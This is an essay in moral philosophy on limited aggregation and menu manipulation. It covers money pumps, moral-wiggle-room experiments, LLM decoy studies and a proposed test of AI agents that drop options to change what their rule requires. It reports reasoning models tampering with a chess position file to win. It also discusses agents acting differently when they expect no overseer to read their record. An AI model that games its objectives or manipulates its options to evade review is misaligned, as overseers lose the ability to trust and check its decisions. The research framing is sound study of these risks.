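Decision theorists have studied these ways of choosing for decades, mostly in connection with people whose preferences run in a cycle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first example, from 1955. A dean offers you a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more, so you pay the dean $20 to exchange contracts. You prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, for the prestige, so you pay another $20 to switch. But you prefer the full professorship to the associate professorship, so you pay a third $20 to get it back. You now have your original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades. The argument is that preferences that allow this must be irrational.

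An agent falls for this if it assesses each trade as though it were the only one it would make, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. A sophisticated agent predicts what it would do at each later stage, starting from the last, and takes those predictions into account. It sees that accepting the second trade would lead to paying for the third, so it stops after the first. The authority that looked all the way ahead was making sophisticated choices.

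Foresight does not stop every money pump. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe a version that puts the costly offer first. Translated into claims, it could run over three days:

- On Monday, the authority can save the dying patient with a treatment that leaves a permanent scar, or wait.
- On Tuesday, it can cure the million headaches, or wait.
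- On Wednesday, it can prevent the hundred injuries, or save the same patient with a treatment that leaves no scar.

On Wednesday, the agent would prevent the injuries. On Tuesday, it would therefore be choosing between curing the headaches and preventing the injuries, and would cure the headaches. So on Monday it is choosing between saving the patient with a scar and curing the headaches, and it saves the patient. Because of the cycle, the patient is left with a scar, though the agent could have saved the same patient without one by waiting twice, and nobody else would have been worse off.

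Because the agent acts on the first day, this version needs only a modest assumption about its foresight, which is that it trusts its own judgement at stages it could reach without having made a mistake. Other versions assume that it would go on trusting its judgement even after making one.

Privitera similarly argues that if morality requires people to do the right thing even at a moderate sacrifice, Voorhoeve's rule would sometimes require them to make sacrifices that achieve nothing. It is less clear whether this refutes a rule. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found an earlier pump that works on agents with foresight if the exploiter is persistent enough, but questions whether being exploitable necessarily proves irrationality. For a moral rule, the scar seems more serious than the lost money, because the person who bears it did not choose the rule.

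An authority that applied Global ARC to every result still open would avoid this problem. On Monday, it would rank both ways of saving the patient, the headaches and the injuries together, and decide on the injuries. It would reach the same decision on Tuesday and Wednesday, because saving the patient would still be possible and would keep the headaches from counting. So it would not need to stick to a plan it no longer agreed with. *Bracketing Cluelessness* defends a different rule, for cases where an agent can't tell how its options affect some people. It answers the same charge similarly, by extending the rule to sequences of choices so that the rule never recommends giving up value for nothing in return.

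### Sticking to a plan after an option has gone

The difficulty returns when A becomes unavailable after the authority has planned to prevent the injuries. The authority must then choose between B and C, and the rule requires C. A resolute agent would still fund B, because it follows the plan it adopted even where it would have chosen differently without one.

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments. If the agent follows its plan while preferring, all things considered, not to, it acts against a judgement that already takes into account everything it cares about. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it concedes that its original preferences were the problem. If it comes to value sticking to plans for its own sake, it gives weight to a sunk cost, since it can no longer get A whatever it does.

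These objections rest on the principle that only what the agent can still reach should affect its choice. That principle is more plausible for preferences than for morality, where past promises and debts affect what someone ought to do now. Gustafsson discusses an example from Mark Machina in which a mother has one treat and two children. At first she doesn't mind which child gets it, but once she tosses a coin and Abigail wins, she prefers to give it to Abigail. Gustafsson replies that giving Abigail the treat fairly is a different outcome from giving it to her unfairly, so the mother is not really basing her choice on a part of the decision she can no longer reach.

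A defender of resolute choice could use the same reply. Suppose the authority gave up the dying person because it was going to prevent a hundred serious injuries. If it then cures the headaches instead, it loses that justification, and curing headaches after abandoning someone seems worse than curing them when no rescue was ever possible. This is a better reason to stick to the plan than mere attachment to it. But it applies only when the agent chose to give up the rescue. If the treatment became impossible through nobody's fault, the authority abandoned no one, and the case for sticking to the plan is much weaker.

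Another version of resolute choice holds that once an agent adopts a plan, it can no longer depart from it. Gustafsson finds it implausible that people can bind themselves just by adopting a plan. He adds that if an agent does have a way to remove its later options, using it is an extra option that should be included in the description of the problem from the start. For example, Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and these were separate options.

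For an agent that shapes its own menu, the extra option is often real. The authority that starts with A and C might be able to develop B and also sign an irrevocable contract for the life-saving treatment. Full foresight then gives a different answer. If the authority creates B, it will end up preventing the injuries with the contract and curing the headaches without it. If it doesn't create B, it will save the life. All three results are now open at the first stage, so Global ARC selects preventing the injuries. The authority therefore signs the contract, giving up the power to drop A to reach a result that it otherwise had to forgo.

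### Decisions that come one at a time

Even an agent with no influence over its options can do badly by following the rule one choice at a time. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues from such cases that no version of limited aggregation is adequate and that we should add up all claims without limit. As Wu presents the argument, it starts from the common view that you should cure a stranger's headache even at a tiny risk of killing someone else. People take such risks whenever they drive to fetch somebody an aspirin. The argument then turns to a corridor with an enormous number of buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives another person a ticket in a lottery whose winner dies. There are as many tickets as buttons. Pressing any one button seems just like curing the single headache, but pressing them all cures a vast number of headaches and is certain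 to kill someone. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, had already argued for the same conflict using risks to the people whose headaches the agent cures.

Wu shows that the problem does not depend on risk. Assume that 20 arms outweigh one life, 20 fingers outweigh one arm, and no number of fingers outweighs a life. You know that you will face three choices, each affecting different people:

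| Day | The rule requires you to save | Instead of |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

By the end of Wednesday, you have saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. Choosing the other option each day would have saved twice as many of each. If you had faced a single choice between the two packages, any sensible version of limited aggregation would have required you to choose the larger one.

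Turning this into a refutation requires principles that connect choices over time. Wu identifies three: that you should judge each choice in a series as you would judge it alone, that a series is permissible if every choice in it is, and that if a series is permissible, so is choosing its overall outcome in one go. Though these sound harmless, together they cause trouble in other cases. Suppose you don't prefer coffee with a dollar to tea, or tea with a dollar to coffee. You may then take tea on Monday instead of coffee with a dollar, and coffee on Tuesday instead of tea with a dollar. You end up with one tea and one coffee when you could have had both and two dollars. The principles imply that you may choose this outcome directly, but you never would. People who find such preferences reasonable therefore already have reason to doubt the principles.

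Wu thinks the problem arises because the principles combine two ways of thinking about choice. An agent with what Wu calls the Immediate Perspective considers only the effects of the choice in front of it, including effects on its later options. An agent with the Planning Perspective considers everything it could bring about through the whole series of choices and aims for one of the best results. With a transitive ranking and finitely many choices, both perspectives lead to the same choices, so we rarely notice that we rely on both. Under limited aggregation they can lead to different choices, and Wu thinks defenders of limited aggregation should pick one perspective for any given case.

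This is a good reply to the charge of contradiction, but each perspective has a drawback that matters more when the agent arranges its own decisions. Horton objects that, under the Immediate Perspective, you must end up with the smaller package if you choose day by day, but would have to take the larger one if you could also save either whole package on Monday. Horton objects to the Planning Perspective with a case in which your heart is weak and you may not live past Monday. Under this perspective, you should start by saving the two lives if you will face all three choices, but save the 40 arms if you will face only the first. Wu answers that each objection relies on the rival perspective, so neither counts against limited aggregation once we have settled on one. Wu may be right, but an agent with the Immediate Perspective could then decide whom to help by bundling its choices or spreading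 them out, and one with the Planning Perspective could do so by arranging to hand over to someone else on Tuesday.

Wu also suggests that the right perspective may depend on the case. In the three-day series, each choice affects different people, and respect for their separateness may rule out trading one day's claims against another's. Planning seems more appropriate where the choices affect the same people repeatedly. The authority's decisions about whether to create B and drop A affect the same three groups throughout, so Wu's suggestion favours ranking whole plans and preventing the injuries.

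In *Sequential Dominance and the Anti-Aggregation Principle*, Gustafsson (2015) presents cases in which an agent must either let many minor harms outweigh a much more serious one or knowingly perform a sequence of acts that leaves everyone worse off than another sequence would. The conflict arises however much worse a harm has to be to count as much more serious. At least some people in these cases must be affected by more than one of the acts. Otherwise, some act would have to be worse for everyone it affects, and no plausible limit on aggregation would require that act. Wu's defender of limited aggregation therefore has good reason to plan ahead in these cases.

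### When everyone would prefer a smaller menu

The agent may also not know which options it will have. In Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, you captain a ship carrying medicine and receive distress calls from three islands. On the first, one person will die without the medicine. On the second, 1,000 people will each lose an arm, and on the third, 1,000,000 people will each lose a finger. Fog hides your position, but you know that you can reach only two of the islands, one of them after a stressful delay. There are three equally likely possibilities:

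| Closer island | Farther island | Out of reach | Limited aggregation favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 1,000 arms | 1,000,000 fingers | 1,000 arms |
| 1,000 arms | 1,000,000 fingers | 1 death | 1,000,000 fingers |
| 1,000,000 fingers | 1 death | 1,000 arms | 1 death |

The rule favours the farther island in each case, so it seems you should head there without waiting for the fog to clear. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever way you go, and if you always head for the farther island, those you rescue wait longer. Before anyone knows where the ship is, your policy is therefore worse for all 1,001,001 islanders, and Kowalczyk remarks that they would vote unanimously to replace you.

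Defenders of limited aggregation can avoid this result by adopting the ex-ante version of the view, which weighs each person's expected gain or loss before the uncertainty is resolved. On this version, you should go to the closer island. The ex-post version, which determines which claims are relevant separately in each possible situation and then takes the average, implies that you should go to the farther one. Kowalczyk leaves the choice between the two versions to defenders of limited aggregation.

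The puzzle also bears on whether it is wrong to remove an option. Suppose the fog will lift before you set out. You know you will follow the rule and sail past the closer island, so you pour away the fuel needed to reach the farther one. Every islander keeps the same chance of rescue, and nobody has to wait. You have deliberately changed your menu so that the rule will require something different, and everyone affected would have asked you to. Once the fog lifts, the people on the farther island may well complain. But an overseer who treated every deliberate removal as manipulation would prohibit one that improves everybody's prospects.

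### Failing to look for an option

All of these agents change their menus knowingly. But a health authority may never ask whether a treatment exists for a fatal disease simply because it hasn't thought to ask.

The argument for dropping A relied on the fact that the dying person would die either way. Wu's account of reasons gives some grounds for resisting that argument. On the Immediate Perspective, someone's fate gives you no reason to act if your act affects neither them nor how you can affect them later. In Wu's example, you could improve David Attenborough's lunch next Sunday by snapping your fingers. That gives you no reason to do anything on Monday. But if a friend asks you on Monday to promise not to snap, Attenborough's lunch does seem to count against promising. Wu tentatively proposes that a person's fate can bear on an act if the act would add to or detract from your later reasons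 for helping them.

Looking for a treatment and keeping a contract both affect what the authority can later do for the patient. If something like Wu's proposal is right, the patient's fate is a reason to look, whether or not the authority would gain by not looking. Failing to look can then be wrong even without a motive, just as a doctor who forgets to order an obvious test does wrong without wishing the patient harm.

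How much the patient's fate counts must depend on the chance of success, and the ex-ante and ex-post versions give very different answers. Suppose a search would use up the money for the million headache cures, and the authority can treat the patient if the search succeeds. On the ex-ante version, a 10% chance of success gives the patient a claim of strength 10. Headaches count against a claim that weak, so the authority should cure them. Once the chance exceeds 20%, the patient's claim exceeds 20, the headaches no longer count, and the authority must search.

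On the ex-post version, the headaches are irrelevant if the treatment exists but count in full if it doesn't, because then no life is at stake. With a 99% chance of success, the patient's side comes to 99, while the 1% chance of giving up headache relief worth 100,000 for nothing comes to 1,000. The authority would have to search only if the chance of success were above 99.9%. This is very implausible for a view designed to stop headaches from outweighing a life, and it suggests that anyone who wants limited aggregation to govern searches should prefer the ex-ante version.

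So a motive isn't necessary for wrongdoing, but it helps predict what the agent will overlook next. A careless authority will miss some treatments for fatal diseases and some headache remedies, while one that wants to fund the headache remedy will tend to miss only the options that would prevent it from doing so.

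## Looking at evidence from people and AI systems

In experiments, people often avoid finding out what others need or being asked to provide it, and some pay to do so. There is good evidence that an extra option can shift an AI system's choice, but much less on whether AI systems would add or remove options to shift a choice.

### Paying to avoid a request

In a dictator game, one participant (the dictator) divides a sum of money with an anonymous receiver, who has to accept the result. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University $10 each. After the dictators had decided on a division, the experimenters unexpectedly offered each of them the option to take $9 and leave instead, in which case the receiver would get nothing and never hear about the game.

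Leaving makes no sense for someone who cares only about how much money each person gets. A selfish dictator should keep all $10, and one who wants the receiver to have something could keep $9 and give $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators left, as did 9 of 21 in a second study. Of the 43 dictators in these two groups who had planned to give something, 17 left. The dictators had first allocated about $152 to the receivers, who ended up with about $94.

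The second study also included a private game. Receivers got any gift as an extra payment for an earlier task and never learned that another participant had chosen the amount. Only 1 of 24 dictators paid to leave this game. Dana and colleagues conclude that people left the ordinary game to escape the receiver's expectations. If they had only wanted to avoid the choice, or thought the experimenters expected them to accept the offer to leave, they should have left the private game too. The inference seems fair, though the groups were small and a dictator may feel less torn when nobody expects a gift.

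Dana and colleagues suggest a formula for the dictator's utility, X − m − α|μ − m|. Here X is the sum to divide, m is the gift, μ is the gift the dictator thinks the receiver expects, and α is how much the dictator minds missing that expectation. Suppose the receiver expects $5 and α is 0.5. Keeping all $10 has a utility of 7.5 and giving $5 has a utility of 5, but leaving with $9 has a utility of 9 because the receiver expects nothing. The formula does not fit everybody. It implies that someone who gives more than $1 purely to meet expectations should leave, but 26 of the 43 givers stayed. Many of them probably cared about the receiver.

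A dictator who leaves can no longer share, much as a health authority that lets a contract lapse can no longer save a patient. But their motives differ. An authority that drops a life-saving treatment because Global ARC favours the result has the same reason to do so whether or not the patients find out, whereas the dictators almost stopped leaving when the receivers could not find out. So the experiment is better evidence that people avoid being seen to fall short than that they avoid rules they sincerely accept.

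Outside the laboratory, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) ran a door-to-door charity collection for *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*. They left flyers on some households' doorknobs announcing exactly when the collector would call. This let people arrange to be home if they enjoy giving, or out if they hate refusing. The working-paper version reports that the flyer reduced the share of households opening the door by 10 to 25%. When it included a "Do Not Disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 30%, mostly because there were fewer donations under $10.

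Some of the people who didn't open the door may have disliked interruptions. The fall in giving suggests that others would have donated only because refusing was unpleasant. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that refusing a collector is as bad for a person as losing $3.80 if the charity is in their own state and $1.40 if it is elsewhere, and that the campaigns left potential donors worse off on average. In a 2012 post on Oxford University Press's blog, they recommend letting households opt out. Few people would call it manipulation to avoid a collector who has no special claim on them, so it matters whose claims a person is avoiding.

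Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main entrances of a supermarket. More people gave when both entrances had a bell ringer, which made avoidance harder. When the bell ringers asked aloud for donations, giving rose sharply, but so did avoidance. Andreoni and colleagues think shoppers avoid a direct request because they know it will arouse their empathy and lead them to give. Unlike a fear of looking mean, this would be a reason for avoidance even if nobody were watching.

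### Choosing not to know

People can also keep the same options but avoid learning how those options affect others. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had one participant, the dictator, choose between $6 for themselves and $1 for the receiver (option A), or $5 each (option B). In another version, a coin toss had already determined whether the receiver's two payments were swapped, so A might pay the receiver $5 and B only $1. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half did not.

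Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, checked whether people had merely been avoiding the effort of a click or the short delay, or found it easier to do harm by doing nothing. They replaced the button with two folders, one revealing the receiver's payments and one not, so both choices took the same effort. The experimenters also could not tell who had chosen what. The results were similar:

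| | Dana, Weber and Kuang | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Chose $5 each when the payments were visible | 74% | 78% |
| Chose $5 each when the payments started out hidden and interests conflicted | 37% | 22% |
| Chose not to look | About half | 53% |

Larson and Capra had only 54 participants, including the receivers, so their percentages are rough, but the difference between the visible and hidden versions was statistically significant.

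If the dictator hasn't looked, A and B both give the receiver an expected $3. A pays the dictator a dollar more, so choosing A at that point is reasonable even for someone who cares about the receiver. The harm comes entirely from the decision not to look, so an overseer who examined only the final choice would find nothing wrong. Such an overseer would also find nothing wrong with the final choice of the health authority that never looked for a third treatment.

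Grossman, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that many people look at the other person's payments after making their decision but not before, and that some will pay to stay ignorant. Grossman argues that people want to think well of themselves, and that ignorance gives them an excuse even when they chose it. This behavior is hard to explain if people care only about what others think of them, though they could care about both that and their self-image. If Grossman is right, people sometimes manipulate a standard they apply to themselves.

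### Why fewer options can be better

In several economic models, an extra option can make someone worse off, which standard theory rules out because the person can ignore it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation (2001), a dieter may prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves cake, even if the dieter would order salad in both. The value of a menu is the highest u + v among its options, minus the highest v, where u is how good an option seems on calm reflection and v is how tempting it is. Suppose salad has u = 5 and v = 0, while cake has u = 1 and v = 3. The salad-only menu is worth 5. Adding cake lowers the menu's value to 2 because the dieter still chooses salad but has to resist the cake, which takes effort.

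In Sarver's (2008) model, someone who must choose before knowing which option will turn out best may want fewer options, because they could later regret rejecting any of the others. Dillenberger and Sadowski (2012) model a person who selects a menu in private and then chooses from it in front of others. Choosing selfishly causes shame, which depends on the best available option according to a shared norm. Removing a generous option can therefore reduce the shame of a selfish choice, even if the person would never have chosen the generous one.

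The shame model fits the dictators who paid to leave, and it resembles the case in which an agent removes from its menu a rescue it does not intend to carry out. But a preference for a smaller menu is not necessarily a sign of evasion, since the dieter avoids cake to do what they think best. We also can't assume that an AI system has anything like shame, temptation or regret. If it changes its menu, the reason is more likely to be an outside goal or the rule itself.

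### Menus that someone else has written

Researchers have tested how language models respond to options that the models did not add themselves. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hire for six jobs. One candidate for a nursing post had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while another had six years of clinical decision-making and three of patient care. The researchers then added a decoy, a candidate with two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care, who had less of both than the first candidate but more patient care than the second. Adding a decoy like this made both models more likely to hire the candidate who was better than the decoy in every respect, except when GPT-4 chose a mechanical engineer. Telling the models to beware of decoys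 did not remove the effect. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) had already tested language models for the same effect in choices between products.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same effect. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models a choice between two investments, then added a third with lower returns and higher risk than either. They used an index on which 1 means the odds between the original two stayed the same and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. Average scores ranged from 0.920 for the small Llama 3.1 to 0.122 for Gemma 4, with GPT-4o at 0.301 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.503. The models' order of preference was much more stable than the odds, so a worse third option would usually change the decision only when the first two were nearly equal.

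One likely cause is sensitivity to position. Several low-scoring models also strongly tended to pick a particular label when two investments were identical. A model that reacts to where an option appears on a list isn't following a principle under which the new option matters. Buchanan and Foster also made the models answer without reasoning first, which may exaggerate such effects.

In the largest of these tests, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that sorts text into categories by returning a probability for each option on a list. Every kind of added option shifted the odds between the right answer and its closest rival by more than random variation could explain. Typical shifts were between about 22% and 68%, and even options that received a thousandth of the probability or less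 had an effect. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the dependence on the list, but the model picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Scoring options separately may therefore reduce accuracy, though sorting bank queries is very different from weighing people's claims.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Each model faced 12 sets of comparisons. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority judgements fitted a single ranking, but in only 8 did its answers match that ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. When the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five seemed to have nearly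 the same stable moral ranking, although that ranking had not appeared in their separate sets.

Wasson and colleagues argue that we should not credit a model with weighing moral values unless its choices can be ranked. This seems too strong. An agent that followed limited aggregation perfectly would choose in a cycle between the life, the injuries and the headaches, so it would fail the test even though it was weighing claims as it should. The effects of presentation order are stronger evidence against the models, because no version of limited aggregation makes the verdict depend on which option comes first. These models also answered without reasoning, so the result may not hold for agents that deliberate.

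*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that language models making healthcare decisions chose a third option, "decide randomly", in 79.3% of trials when it was available. They chose it in 73.5% of trials when it was worded "flip a coin" and in 59.1% when it was worded "decline to choose". These high figures do not show that the models' choices are menu-dependent, because a model with a fixed ranking would also switch to a new option that it ranked highest. The wording shouldn't matter much if the options amount to the same thing, though declining to choose arguably differs from holding a lottery.

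*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that shopping agents can also be swayed. In over 80,000 trials with 17 models, the order of products, their prices and short persuasive messages all influenced what the agents bought. In each of these experiments, somebody else wrote the menu and the model reacted to it, so other people can manipulate the model's choice. Valkanova and Yordanov point out, for instance, that a job applicant could send in a second, worse CV under a false name. The experiments don't show that a model would write a menu in order to change its own verdict, although an agent that lists its own options could accidentally shift its choice through what it lists.

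### Models that write their own options

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, gave 13 models moral dilemmas with two options each and asked for two more. A compromise had to preserve something important from each side, and a reframed alternative had to change the conflict itself, for example by bringing in a person whom the original dilemma left out. Human volunteers also wrote alternatives for 164 dilemmas.

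Evaluators preferred the models' alternatives in head-to-head comparisons. GPT-5's reframed alternatives won 67.7% of their comparisons overall, against 23.7% for the human ones. On feasibility alone, the two were almost level, at 43.8% and 43.0%, so much of GPT-5's advantage may come from how well its proposals read.

Choi and colleagues also added alternatives to 307 dilemmas and asked people and 15 models to choose among all four options:

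| Who chose | Chose an added option when people wrote it | Chose an added option when GPT-5 wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| 15 language models, on average | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The models chose an added option twice as often when GPT-5 had written it as when a person had, while people chose both kinds about equally often. Some of this gap may reflect the dilemmas themselves, because the human and GPT-5 options belonged to different ones. If the gap is real, an agent that writes its own options may favour them over the ones it was given.

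A compromise might act as an intermediate option under a rule for weighing claims, and a reframed alternative that brings in a new person might exclude other claims under Global ARC. But Choi and colleagues asked for the alternatives, and the models could not gain a verdict by writing them. Each model supplied just one compromise and one reframed alternative per dilemma, so the experiment doesn't show which ideas the models considered and dropped.

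There is some evidence that AI agents will change a situation to satisfy the literal wording of an objective. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess engine. Some of the reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, often tampered with the game, for example by trying to rewrite the file that recorded the position. GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told it that normal play would not work.

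Rewriting the chess position resembles dropping a rescue from the menu because in both cases the agent leaves the standard as it is and changes the facts it applies to. But the chess agents were trying to win because their instructions gave them that goal. The experiment makes it more plausible that an agent with an outside goal would manipulate its menu. It provides little evidence about an agent whose only goal is to follow a rule for weighing claims. Dropping a treatment may also look like routine administration, unlike rewriting a chess position.

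### What a direct test would measure

None of these experiments tests an agent that follows a rule for weighing claims and also makes its own options. To test one, researchers would first have to check that it applies the rule correctly to options they supply. Under Global ARC with the original claim strengths, an agent that can save the life (A), prevent the injuries (B) or cure the headaches (C) should choose B. If the researchers remove A, it should choose C. An agent that failed this check might later drop A by mistake rather than to manipulate the rule.

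The agent would then decide whether to renew the contract for A before choosing what to fund. If it foresees its later choice, the earlier arguments predict different behaviour depending on its instructions and powers:

| Instructions | What the agent can drop | Verdict if it keeps A | Verdict if it drops A | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Global ARC | A only | B | C | Drops A |
| Follow Global ARC | A or B | B | C | Keeps A |
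| Obey Global ARC when funding, but try to get C funded | A or B | B | C | Drops A |
| Add up all claims without limit | A only | C | C | No reason either way |

The last row is a control for other reasons an agent might cancel contracts, such as saving money or keeping its records tidy. An agent that cancelled only for those reasons would do so about as often when adding without limit as under Global ARC. If it dropped A much more often under Global ARC, the rule would be the likely cause. Comparing the first two rows would help to show whether the motive comes from the rule or from an outside goal, since only an agent with a goal of its own should still drop A once it can also drop B.

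Researchers could borrow some variations from the human experiments. They could charge the agent for dropping A, as Dana and colleagues charged dictators a dollar to leave, and measure how much it will pay. They could also vary whether the agent expects anyone to read the record of its decision. If it drops A only when it expects no one to read the record, it is probably concerned about the overseer.

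The agent's search for options needs a separate test. Researchers could hide treatments for fatal diseases, serious injuries and headaches in a large catalogue, ask the agent to list options, and count the treatments it misses. They would know which treatments were there to find, whereas the overseer of a real health authority usually would not. If most of the treatments the agent missed were for fatal diseases, and it missed fewer of these when finding them would not change the verdict, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation.

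The researchers would need to shuffle the order of the options and repeat each case many times, because order affected the models so much in Wasson and colleagues' experiment. They should also look at each case before averaging, because an agent that dropped A whenever doing so led to C, and dropped C whenever doing so led to A, might appear on average to have no preference between the two.

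## Choosing a rule that is harder to manipulate

If tests showed that an agent changes which options it has in order to change what its rule requires, one response would be to give it a rule that ranks all possible options in one fixed order. Losing an option it was not going to choose would then never change its choice. Several rules work this way, but each conflicts with at least one of the judgements that made limited aggregation attractive.

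### A fixed line between serious and minor claims

*Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (Liao and Lim 2024) defends the Threshold Approach. The agent uses the same standard in every choice to decide whether a claim is serious, without comparing the claim with others. It then adds up the serious claims and gives minor claims no weight against them.

The standard comes from Liao's theory of fundamental conditions, the things people need to pursue the activities at the centre of a good life, such as close relationships, learning and play. Death, paralysis and the loss of a limb or even a finger threaten these conditions, while liver spots, grazes and hangovers do not. Liao and Lim don't insist on this theory, and point out that Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities would draw the line between these two groups of harms in roughly the same place.

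Suppose serious injuries fall above the line and headaches below it. With the original claim strengths, the totals are 100 for A, 1,000 for B and 0 for C, so the agent should prevent the injuries (B). It should still do so if the life-saving option (A) disappears. Adding 300 headaches to each of two competing groups also makes no difference, because the headaches add nothing to either total.

This stability comes from dropping the judgement that a million headaches outweigh a hundred serious injuries. The drawback is clearer in Mann's choice between preventing 1,000 injuries and preventing 999 while also curing a million headaches. Under Global ARC, an agent that wants to prevent all 1,000 injuries could exclude the headaches by adding a rescue it would never carry out. The Threshold Approach stops this manipulation only by always requiring the result the manipulator wants, since the headaches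 never count and the agent must prevent the thousandth injury whether or not anybody is dying.

The approach also withstands bundling. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, shows that merging two winners always produces a winner if the ranking is transitive and the agent can ignore whatever is equally good on both sides. Suppose ward A beats ward B, and ward C beats ward D. Then A and C together beat B and C, which beat B and D. This reasoning usually fails under limited aggregation, but it holds under the Threshold Approach as long as each claim has a fixed strength.

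In the hospital example with one death, 100 cases of paraplegia, five lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers, three ways of arranging the decisions led to three different results. Liao and Lim count a lost finger as serious, so on their view the hospital saves the limbs and the fingers under all three arrangements. If the line for seriousness were higher and excluded fingers, the hospital would save the limbs and prevent the paraplegia when it made each decision separately. But if administrators packaged the paraplegia with the death, and the limbs with the fingers, the hospital could no longer do both. Bundling would then change who gets help by removing the best combination, which can happen under any rule.

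### What the line costs

Any line separates some claims that look almost the same. Suppose a 1-inch cut is just serious enough to count and a 0.9-inch cut is not. The agent must then prevent one 1-inch cut rather than any number of 0.9-inch cuts, and enough 1-inch cuts outweigh a death. Liao and Lim accept both results. They argue that if a 1-inch cut is above the line, it must do something a 0.9-inch cut does not, such as damage a muscle the person needs to move about. This argument is more convincing for cuts than for mobility in general, which a person can lose by degrees. Liao and Lim also allow the line to be fuzzy, with cuts between 0.5 and 1.5 inches neither clearly serious nor clearly minor. A fuzzy line is more believable, but a manipulative agent could count 0.8-inch cuts in one decision and ignore them in the next.

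The agent may also influence whether a claim counts as minor or serious. Liao and Lim count a mild headache as minor if it comes from eating ice cream too quickly and serious if it comes from a brain tumour. A health authority that decides which patients to scan therefore has some control over which headaches it knows to be serious.

In another of Liao and Lim's cases, the agent can save one person's limb or give a million people a million dollars each, which they would spend on luxuries. The Threshold Approach favours saving the limb. Liao and Lim accept this result because they think nobody has a duty to give people money for luxuries, even if doing so would produce a better outcome. That is plausible for a private donor but harder to accept for a government, which ordinarily provides many things that people could live well without.

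When only minor claims are at stake, the version Liao and Lim prefer permits the agent to help but doesn't require it to. The agent may also spare five people from liver spots when it could have spared ten. An agent with an outside goal can therefore fund whichever minor remedy it likes without manipulating anything.

One could instead require the agent to satisfy as many minor claims as it can. Liao and Lim think this causes a problem when each option also saves a life. If the agent must save one person and cure ten cases of liver spots, rather than save another person and cure five, the second person loses any chance of rescue because of liver spots, which seems disrespectful. If the agent may choose either option, it can escape its duty to the ten by attaching a rescue to each option. Where manipulation is the main worry, letting minor claims break ties seems better, because it keeps the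 ranking fixed and blocks this escape. Rüger accepts this kind of tie-breaking on the grounds that any additional reason should settle a choice between equals.

### When one person can gain or lose by different amounts

The Threshold Approach is stable only if the other options don't affect how strong a claim is. In Mann's disaster case, death is 0, full health is 100 and a headache subtracts 1. If claims of at least 10 count as serious, the agent should save the patient as long as it lacks the option in which everyone dies. Once it has that option, if it measures claims from each person's worst alternative, each headache becomes part of a claim far above the threshold, and the agent must cure the headaches, as under Global ARC.

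Measuring claims from the next-highest level creates the opposite problem. An agent that adds ten evenly spaced partial rescues divides the patient's claim into eleven steps of about 9 each, all below the line. No claim then counts as serious, so the rule permits the agent to cure the headaches.

Comparing the options in pairs avoids both problems, but cycles can return. In the earlier case with three people at levels 0, 1 and 2, a line at 1.5 makes each gain of 1 minor and each loss of 2 serious, so the three options form a cycle.

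An agent can also divide a serious loss into minor ones. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2009) describe three distributions that form a cycle when the agent always satisfies the strongest claim in a pair. Two people start at 0 and a third at 25. The agent can raise the first person to 1 by lowering the third to 17, and then raise the second to 1 by lowering the third to 15. If a claim's strength is the difference between the square roots of the person's levels before and after the change, each gain has a strength of 1. The third person's losses have strengths of about 0.88 and 0.25, or 1.13 if the agent imposes them together. If only claims above 1.05 count as serious, each loss is minor but the combined loss is serious. An agent that compares minor claims by their strength when no claim is serious would therefore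 take both steps, although the rule would forbid it to make the whole change at once.

The line can instead be set at a fixed level of well-being. Under one rule that Fleurbaey and colleagues discuss, the agent adds up how far each person falls below the line and chooses the option with the smallest total. It breaks ties by overall well-being, with extra weight for the badly off. If the line is at 50, the rescue in the disaster case leaves nobody below it, the cure leaves one person 50 below it, and the disaster leaves 1,000,001 people 50 below it. The agent saves the patient whether or not the disaster is available, and partial rescues don't give it a way to avoid doing so. The three-person cycle also disappears, because each option contains the same three levels of well-being.

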